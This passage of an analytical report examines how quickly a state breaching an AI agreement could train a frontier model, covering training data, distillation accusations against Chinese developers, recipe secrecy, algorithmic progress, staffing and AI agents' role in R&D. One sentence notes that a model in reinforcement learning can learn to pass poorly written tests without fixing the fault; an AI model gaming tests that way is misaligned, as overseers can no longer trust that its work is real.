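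Public datasets have reached a similar size. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts FineWeb, a collection of English web text, at more than 18.5 trillion tokens. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) has 24 trillion. HPLT 3.0, which covers almost 200 languages, has 30 trillion and comes with the software used to build it, according to Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026). *Common Corpus* (2025), whose creators cleared the licences for its text, has only about 2 trillion.

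| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion |
| Filtered dataset from Li and colleagues | 3.8 trillion |
| FineWeb | 18.5 trillion |
| Essential-Web v1.0 | 24 trillion |
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4 (private) | 32 trillion |
| *Needed for the baseline run* | *41 trillion* |
| *Needed for a run ten times as large* | *129 trillion* |
| Unfiltered crawl from Li and colleagues | 240 trillion |

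These collections draw largely on the same crawls, so adding up their sizes would count many pages twice. But developers can use good text more than once. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier research that found diminishing returns only after about four passes. HPLT 3.0 would supply 41 trillion tokens in less than one and a half passes, although a newcomer might not want so much text in minor languages.

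The rule of 20 tokens per weight may give too low a figure for current models, many of which use only some of their weights for each token. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia used 20 trillion tokens to train a model that uses 55 billion weights at a time, or about 360 tokens per weight in use. At the same ratio, the baseline run would need 174 trillion tokens, more than four passes over HPLT 3.0. A newcomer would then have to loosen its filters, train a larger model on less text, or use existing models to generate more text.

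Nvidia has already done the last of these on a large scale. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it had a model rewrite web pages of fairly good quality, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. This takes AI chips, but not many. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOPs per weight in use, so a model that uses 3 billion weights per token could write that much text with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Even at 5 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need only about three days, plus the time to process the original pages.

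The model Soofi S shows how far public data can take a new project. The consortium behind it trained it on 26.7 trillion tokens between 24 March and 13 May 2026, using up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. About 99 percent of the training data came from sources that anyone can obtain. In the consortium's own tests, Soofi S beat the other models whose developers had published their data as well as their weights. But it is still far from the frontier, for reasons other than a shortage of text. It uses only 3.2 billion weights at a time, so its training took about a thousandth of the compute of the baseline run.

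### What developers keep private

Some of the most useful text is paywalled or under copyright. The consortium's one licensed source was a German news archive of 193 million articles, which made up 1.3 percent of the first phase. A developer that used only openly licensed text would fall much further short, since Common Corpus is about a twentieth of what the baseline run needs. Copyright might do little to deter a state that is willing to break an international agreement.

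Post-training depends more on material that people make for it. Experts write example answers to difficult questions or compare a model's attempts. Public information on prices and delivery times is scarce, so any estimate of the work's cost or duration is a guess. Five hundred specialists who each write four good examples a day would produce 100,000 in ten weeks, provided a state could find that many specialists and someone able to check their work.

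Developers with popular products also learn from their users' requests and complaints. A newcomer can't download this data, though it could collect some by having its civil servants use an existing open model. User data probably matters more for making a product pleasant to use than for reaching the frontier in mathematics or programming.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can score. For example, a task might give the model some faulty software and a set of tests that pass only when the fault is gone. Writing the tests is often harder than writing the rest of the task, because a model can learn to pass a poorly written test without fixing the fault.

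A newcomer could start with public material here too. Nvidia has released some of the tasks and training examples behind Nemotron 3 Ultra, and *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another model, cites Nvidia's open library of tasks and scoring programs. By Nvidia's measurements, Nemotron 3 Ultra performs about as well as other leading open models. That comparison leaves out the best closed models, so it can't show that public tasks are enough to reach the frontier.

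Developers can also target specific weaknesses. Nvidia's engineers used Qwen3, an open Chinese model, to turn facts from Wikipedia into questions, which they added near the end of training a small model. The small model's score on a test of factual knowledge rose from 40 to 50 percent. Adding legal material, much of it machine-written, raised the average score on a set of legal tests from 65 to 75. Some of this data had a similar format to the tests, so the gains in real use may be smaller.

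### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can avoid much of this work by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The stronger model, or teacher, answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer trains a student model to produce similar output. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Nvidia, for example, trained more than ten specialised teachers and then distilled their skills into Nemotron 3 Ultra.

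Open datasets already contain a lot of distilled material. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), Nvidia used Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to generate one widely available set of training examples. Under the dataset's terms, those models' licences also apply to any model that a developer trains on it and then distributes.

Distillation is contentious when a company uses a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

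| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools |

If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of DeepSeek-V4's training text. Distillation on this scale could supply examples and tasks for post-training but could not replace the web text used in pre-training. The skills the three companies allegedly wanted also suggest where they were short of good data. Anthropic says that distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers.

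Distillers can also adapt quickly, if Anthropic's account is right. The company says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI made similar accusations. That same February, it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. On 30 September, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Later press reports, based on anonymous sources, claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had both relied heavily on OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra for their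 latest models.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. After Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation in June, a Chinese industry expert called Anthropic's claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). US agencies backed the accusers in a September advisory that named six Chinese companies (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

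Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because the companies have not published the account records or server logs. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has long campaigned for the chip controls that it says distillation undermines. There is better evidence that distillation is common in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found both researchers and companies using US models to produce training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

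It is less clear how much distillation achieves. Anthropic says it gives developers powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of independent development, but provides no measurements. Reuters reports that it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. Distillation should therefore save a newcomer months of writing examples and tasks, but not produce a frontier model by itself.

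A state also can't count on continued access to the best teacher model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its newer safeguards cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK. Developers could also cut off a state openly once it broke an agreement. But the state would keep any answers it had already collected and any open models it had downloaded.

### What a state can prepare in advance

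A state can collect and clean public text, buy licences and hire experts to write examples before it owns a single AI chip, so this work adds no time to a planned breakout. It needs only offices, storage and ordinary computers, so outsiders may find it as hard to spot as early work on a bomb design. A state that waits until the breakout begins might also find less to download, because copyright complaints have already led hosts to remove some public datasets.

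Using models to rewrite text, comparing filters and checking that scoring programs work all require some chips. A state could do all three on the few thousand chips that an agreement might leave it for civilian use.

Even in an unplanned breakout, the state could start pre-training on public text after a few weeks of preparation and gather post-training material during the run. The baseline run would take almost five months on 100,000 H100s but only two weeks on a million, so on the larger cluster a shortage of good post-training tasks could delay the final model.

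The developer can't finish choosing tasks for reinforcement learning until it has a pre-trained model. The tasks have to be the right difficulty for that model, because a task it always or never solves doesn't show which attempts to reinforce. A newcomer can prepare a wide range of tasks in advance, but it has to try them on its own model to learn which are useful.

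## How much of the training recipe is secret?

Anyone can download a complete recipe for a good language model, including the code, data and training records, but the leading developers keep their newest recipes private. A state using methods a year older than theirs might need three to six times as much compute for the same result, which would lengthen the 145-day baseline run to 435–870 days. However, competitors have often worked out the main ideas within months, so an experienced developer is unlikely to be a full year behind.

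### What a recipe contains

A model's architecture is how many layers it has and which calculations each layer performs. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the model can draw directly on any earlier token when it predicts the next one. Many recent transformers are "mixtures of experts", which split much of each layer into parts and use only a few parts for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token.

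The developer then has to divide its compute between a larger model and more text, and choose how the weights will change during training. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes compute if it is too low. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start and lower it towards the end. They also choose the numerical precision, meaning how many bits store each number. Fewer bits save memory and time but cause larger rounding errors.

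The order of the data matters too. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Ai2, a US non-profit. The 32-billion-weight model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and finally on 100 billion to help it handle long documents. The last two stages made up less than 4 percent of the text, but they prepared the model for post-training.

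The reinforcement learning recipe covers which tasks to use, how to score attempts and how to combine the resulting skills. DeepSeek, like Nvidia, trained separate specialist models, then distilled their skills into a single model.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Trying a dozen learning rates on the baseline run would take too much compute for any developer, so researchers try them on small models and extrapolate. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the baseline, takes a single H100 about seven hours.

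They extrapolate with a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss, the model's average error in predicting text. A common form is

$$L = E + aC^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $E$ is the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. Researchers estimate $E$, $a$ and $b$ from small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that $b$ was about 0.093 for their small transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes 19 percent of the removable error.

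A small error in $b$ leads to a large error in predicted compute over a long extrapolation. Suppose a developer estimates $b$ as 0.093 from test runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, but the true value is 0.088. The baseline run would then need 2.4 times as much compute to reach the predicted loss, so it would take 348 days instead of 145.

Researchers predict training settings in a similar way. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested learning rates on models of three sizes, with two ratios of data to weights, then fitted a formula that gave the best rate for other sizes.

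Small models are also hard to compare, because on difficult tests they may do no better than guessing. Ettinger and colleagues dealt with this by averaging scores over groups of similar tasks, using substitute measures that can show differences between small models, and either adding questions to noisy tests or dropping those tests.

A cautious developer can approach the full size in steps. If it trains one model with a tenth of the baseline compute, another with a hundredth, and so on, all the trial runs together take about 16 days on 100,000 H100s. The trials add little time and can catch problems early, though repeating a failed one takes longer and some problems appear only in the final run.

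### When the prediction fails

The best-known failure is a scaling law that OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan published in 2020. They recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase both in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Later work traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his test models.

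The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan tested and diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that by about 10²² FLOP, a developer who followed Kaplan's rule needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who followed the later rule. The same penalty would lengthen the baseline run to almost 18 months. Gundlach and colleagues don't know how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, but skilled researchers could evidently make this mistake and not correct it for two years.

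A new design can also make training unstable. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its results to a signal that passes through the whole model. Hyper-connections, a method from outside DeepSeek, carry several such signals side by side and mix them between layers. When DeepSeek stacked many of these layers, training often became numerically unstable. If each mix amplified the signals by 5 percent, for example, they would grow almost 19-fold over 60 layers.

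DeepSeek solved this by restricting the numbers that control the mixing. They can't be negative, and each row and column of the table that holds them must add up to one. The mixing can then redistribute the signals but not amplify them. This is also true of several such mixes in succession, so the method stays stable in deep models.

Even an established recipe may need fixing. Patel and Han's version of the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, produced sudden spikes in the size of the corrections when they trained on a different dataset, although their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP.

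Many other ideas fail less visibly. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some ideas work only at large scale. For example, training a model to reason step by step would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Developers with few chips may therefore reject ideas that would have worked on a larger model.

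### What developers publish

The fullest public recipes come from developers that also release their weights.

| | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek-V4 | Closed frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture and size | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Number of training tokens | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Training text | Yes | No | No |
| Post-training | Data and code | Description | Outline at most |

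Ai2 also released Olmo 3's training logs and intermediate checkpoints, so a newcomer can compare its run with Ai2's at every stage. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, the size, the training compute and the training method. Epoch AI says too little information about post-training compute is public to estimate how fast post-training methods are improving.

Ai2 needed about 56 days and 1,024 H100s to train and evaluate Olmo 3, its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, once the recipe was settled. Post-training took nine of those days because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. In Ai2's own tests, a later version with more reinforcement learning scored 78 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, against 71 percent for Qwen 3, a leading open model of the same size. It scored 58 percent on a set of difficult science questions, against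 67 percent for Qwen 3. A newcomer that copied the recipe could therefore expect a respectable small model. But pre-training used only about 1/470 of the baseline compute, so these results are weak evidence of how the recipe would perform in a frontier run.

DeepSeek has tested its recipe at a larger scale. Training 49 billion active weights on 33 trillion tokens takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth of the baseline, and 100,000 H100s could do it in less than three days. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model did better on reasoning than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is newer than Grok 4. The three days don't include post-training, experiments or any help from competitors' models. Even so, a state that only wants to match a mid-2025 model may need far less pre-training compute than the baseline run, provided it has 2026 methods and data as good as DeepSeek's.

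In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much private knowledge matters. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by training compute, release date, developer and score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. In their main analysis, the developer's identity explained about 14 percent of the differences in score. They attributed 80 to 90 percent of the very best models' performance to compute.

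This measure of secret knowledge is crude, however. It rates Microsoft as 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer and DeepSeek as only 2.3 times as efficient. Microsoft's figure may largely reflect small models trained on machine-written text that resembles exam material. Models from the same developer also vary widely. After adjusting for release date, those near the top of the range use compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared, so they can't show how much developers gain from private post-training methods.

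### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. Their estimates differ greatly because they cover different periods and types of model.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from two standard tests of text prediction, to separate the effects of compute from those of better methods between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight to nine months, a gain of almost threefold a year. The study covered only pre-training and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate several times too high.

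To cover a wider range of skills, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $S$. They assumed that

$$S = k \ln C + q,$$

where $C$ is training compute, $k$ is how much the score rises with compute, and $q$ is the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared a recipe and differed mainly in compute. Among the leading models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

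$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The result depends heavily on those three families. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of about 4 times, and Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20 times. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50 times.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI is a US research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. For each of several capability levels, its researcher found the model that had reached that level with the least compute by each date between 2023 and 2025, then measured how fast the required compute fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was about 60-fold. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

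He tested this on two models from Qwen, Alibaba's AI team. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, did better on most tests, and took about a tenth of the compute. But critics who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but shifts some of the compute from training to use. The estimate also includes gains from distillation, which depend on access to a stronger model as well as on better methods.

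Patel and Han got a much lower figure by retraining small models with combinations of public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Together, the newer recipes and data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year. Most of the reduction came from better data, which cut compute 12-fold over the whole period, compared with 3.7-fold for better model recipes.

### Converting old methods into extra days

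If methods improve by a factor of $g$ each year and a state's methods are $y$ years behind those assumed in the baseline, its run takes

$$145 \times g^{y}\ \text{days}.$$

| Source of the yearly gain | Gain | 4 months behind | 6 months behind | 1 year behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 169 days | 182 days | 228 days |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 209 days | 251 days | 435 days |
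| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 263 days | 355 days | 870 days |
| MIRI, lower estimate | 16 | 365 days | 580 days | 2,320 days |

At MIRI's higher figure, a run with year-old methods would take 24 years. But MIRI's estimate is mainly about how quickly followers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability level, often with help from existing models, so it doesn't show that a developer a year behind has no chance. The middle two rows are better guides to how much compute older methods need, though their ranges are also wide.

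Year-old methods would add four to ten weeks to the two-week run on a million H100s at the middle two rates, and at least eight years to a run on 10,000 chips.

The conversion also assumes that old methods work equally well in a longer run. A state that used three to six times as much compute would ideally train on 71 to 100 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion, and might not have enough good text. Patel and Han argue that many improvements in model design helped mainly by making larger runs possible, either by preventing instability or by fitting the model into memory. Without such an improvement, training for longer may not help.

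Some improvements help much more at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before it. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed about a sixth as much compute as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and one twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. It finds no training gain from multi-query attention, another well-known change.

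Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues tested several improvements whose individual gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain. When they extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule made up 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes have been public for years, so a newcomer starts with them. Using year-old methods might therefore require less extra compute than the historical average suggests. But this is a long extrapolation from runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it excludes reinforcement learning, where recent progress may have been faster.

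Patel and Han found that the benefits of better data and better model recipes were largely independent, so a newcomer with an old recipe can still get some of the gains from newer public datasets. They warn that the gains from data may be smaller in large models.

### How quickly methods spread

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published its method. If training methods become three to six times as efficient each year, using methods that are four months old would lengthen the baseline run to between 209 and 263 days.

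The true delay in methods is uncertain. OpenAI had been developing o1 before it released the preview, so its lead was probably longer than four months, but DeepSeek may also have started its own work before September. MIRI notes that followers also learn from a first success that the goal is achievable, which helps them even if they learn nothing else. Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek's quick progress is less surprising if it also relied heavily on distillation.

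According to DeepSeek's 2026 report, its newest model is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Having fewer chips could cause that gap even if DeepSeek's methods were equally good, so the origins of the methods in the report are better evidence of a delay in methods. Muon, the formula that DeepSeek used to turn errors into corrections to the weights, dates from 2024, and other researchers developed it further in 2025. Hyper-connections appeared in a 2025 paper, and DeepSeek published its stable version in 2026. So one of China's best developers took about one to two years to put some public ideas into its main model, even though it had matched the general approach of o1 within months.

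Part of that time reflects DeepSeek's release schedule, but the hyper-connections also needed a fix before they worked in a large model. A newcomer can now copy the fix and avoid the unstable runs. It will have more trouble avoiding failed ideas that nobody has written about, unless it can hire people who remember them.

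## Can a newcomer find the people, or use AI instead?

Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, but a much smaller group decides what to train and judges whether the training run is going well. A newcomer would need perhaps 20 to 40 people who have worked on large runs, and only a few companies employ such people. AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps) can already do much of the coding and testing. They are less reliable at choosing what to train, and a state in breakout could lose access to the best agents.

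### How many people does it take?

Developers rarely say how many people worked on a model, so the credits in their technical reports are the best guide. DeepSeek's report on V3, its main model of late 2024, credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. The Llama 3 report credits more than 500. Both counts overstate the labor involved, because someone who helped for a week counts as much as someone who worked on the model for a year.

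In a recorded 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, chief executive Sam Altman said the model had taken "hundreds of people" and almost all of the company's effort. This is according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes with quotations, but Business Insider's account applies the remark to the earlier GPT-4. Altman also asked how few people could retrain GPT-4 with everything OpenAI had since learned and built. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, guessed five to ten.

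Paino's small team would start with OpenAI's code, data and working clusters, which many people spent years building. A newcomer can download substitutes for some of these, so it would need fewer people than OpenAI did, but far more than ten. The table is a rough guess at the smallest practical team for a newcomer that follows a public recipe. The pre-training row uses Paino's five to ten people, and the total is close to DeepSeek's 200, but the other numbers are guesses.

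| Work | People | Of whom experienced in large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the cluster | 30–50 | 3–5 |
| Training software | 20–40 | 4–8 |
| Data | 20–40 | 2–4 |
| Pre-training research | 10–20 | 5–10 |
| Post-training | 30–50 | 4–8 |
| Testing the model | 10–20 | 2–5 |
| Total | 120–220 | 20–40 |

Nobody publishes a count of the people who have led part of a large training run. If about 15 developers have done such runs, and each employs 10 to 30 people who led part of one, there are 150 to 450 such people in the world. A newcomer would have to recruit 4 to 27 percent of them.

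### What did OpenAI's team have to learn?

Even with experienced staff, OpenAI spent about a year preparing for GPT-4.5's main training run, partly on tests at different sizes to check that improvements would last. The project started about two years before the recorded discussion, when the company knew that a large new cluster was coming. Researchers and systems engineers began designing the model and its software together six to nine months before launch.

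The GPT-4.5 team couldn't simply reuse the software from GPT-4. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that no single cluster had enough compute, so the team had to train across several (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*).

The run still produced surprises. The team started it with known problems unsolved, and hardware failed often at first because the chips were a new generation. At one point, engineers were investigating several faults with seemingly different symptoms, and they voted on the most likely cause. The correct answer, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source framework. The bug appeared only in an unusual case that most users never encounter, and fixing it resolved all the symptoms.

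The team also had to judge from noisy measurements whether the model was learning properly, a task one member compared to "reading tea leaves". That judgment resembles the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe in weapons designers. A newcomer can study the training logs that Ai2 released with Olmo 3, but those come from a run hundreds of times smaller than the baseline.

The bug is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, since the experienced engineers guessed wrong and someone found the cause by reading the code. Paino's guess of five to ten people also suggests that much of what OpenAI learned is now in its software, where new staff can use it without repeating the work. A newcomer would have to rebuild that software or steal it.

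Experienced people can also make expensive mistakes about what to train. Lockwood thinks GPT-4.5's quality did not justify the cost of running it. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, an older model.

### Can a state hire them?

Most people with this experience work for companies. Industry produced over 90 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The leading developers keep their newest training methods private, so hiring their staff is one of the few ways to learn those methods.

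Teams of about the right size have changed employers before. 9to5Mac reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited more than 30 experts from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. The company said in its founding statement that knowledge of how frontier systems are trained is concentrated in the top laboratories. It has an interest in that claim because it employs people from those laboratories, but rivals have paid as if they believed it. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive disputed his description of the offers.

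A rich state could afford to hire 40 people at $100 million each. The total cost of $4 billion is less than the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. Persuading them to come would be harder. Murati's recruits joined a well-known former colleague at a new company, but fewer people would move abroad to help a government break an agreement, especially if their own government could punish them.

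A state could recruit more easily before the breakout, when it could offer jobs on a legitimate civilian project. The new staff would remember what had worked and what had failed, but they would still need months to build tools like the ones they had left behind. They might also achieve little under managers who punish bad news, which is how Hymans explained several failed weapons programmes.

A country with many strong graduates may not need to hire foreigners. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind its V2 model had been recruited from abroad. Such a team still has to learn by training models, so it also needs time on a cluster.

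### What can AI agents already do?

Agents do best at engineering tasks with a clear goal. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which uses its model Claude to help develop later Claude models. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), and the last comes from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which covers a later Anthropic post.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main caveat |
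|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Engineers still direct and review the work |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | People set the goal and the tests |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Claude judges which attempts succeeded |
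| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Less than 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | A person sets the task and supervises |

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

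The word "leads" comes from a six-level scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based its estimate on internal records such as Slack messages and found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

The training-code test gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude's 52-fold speedup is impressive, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But a frontier run would gain far less, because its code is much better to begin with. If the run already uses 40 percent of its chips' computing capacity, even perfect use would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

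Agents could help much more with badly tuned software. On Huawei's chips, tuning like the Shenzhen team's would cut the baseline run from 496 days to 169. That work is mostly rewriting code, timing it and checking the results, as in Anthropic's test. But agents may do it less well on Huawei's chips, because there are fewer public examples to learn from.

AI models can also find faults. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, identified the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says a person would normally need two to three days.

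OpenAI reports similar changes in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company claims to have built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Several teams that used to hold office hours to help researchers fix failed experiments saw fewer people come, and one stopped holding them. This is some of the best evidence that agents can give the sort of advice newcomers usually get from experienced colleagues. But OpenAI's agents could draw on code that experienced colleagues had written.

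By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for each workday of human labour in the research organisation. That figure measures how much work people hand over, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions against reading it as the number of researchers that agents could replace. Agents also still need help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A newcomer whose staff could not recognise an agent's mistakes would presumably succeed at fewer of these tasks.

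### Can they choose what to train?

Someone also has to decide which experiments to run, which results to trust and when to start the main run. Researchers often call this skill "research taste". IFP finds signs that AI is improving at it quickly, but considers the evidence less clear than for software engineering.

Anthropic tested Claude on the open AI safety problem of using a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much each method narrowed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

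The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, a problem that human researchers also face when they rely on small experiments. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. An agent can test hundreds of ideas against a score, but a developer preparing a frontier run has to predict which ideas will still work with thousands of times as much compute.

Another Anthropic test used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was rated better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This shows improvement over time but not that Claude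 has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

The developers themselves still leave most of these choices to people. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. At OpenAI, very little of the text that agents produce is high-level planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up.

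Choosing well may matter less for a newcomer than for a leader. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive only years apart. A newcomer aiming at a fixed target can copy those ideas and use AI agents to fix what breaks. But it still has to choose among published recipes that nobody has publicly tested at the scale it needs.

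### Do agents speed up the whole project?

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how AI affects the pace of the company's development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

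Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Public models show less acceleration. IFP notes that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the case for a lasting speedup depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. He reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

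Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Those using the company's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers are unreliable. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

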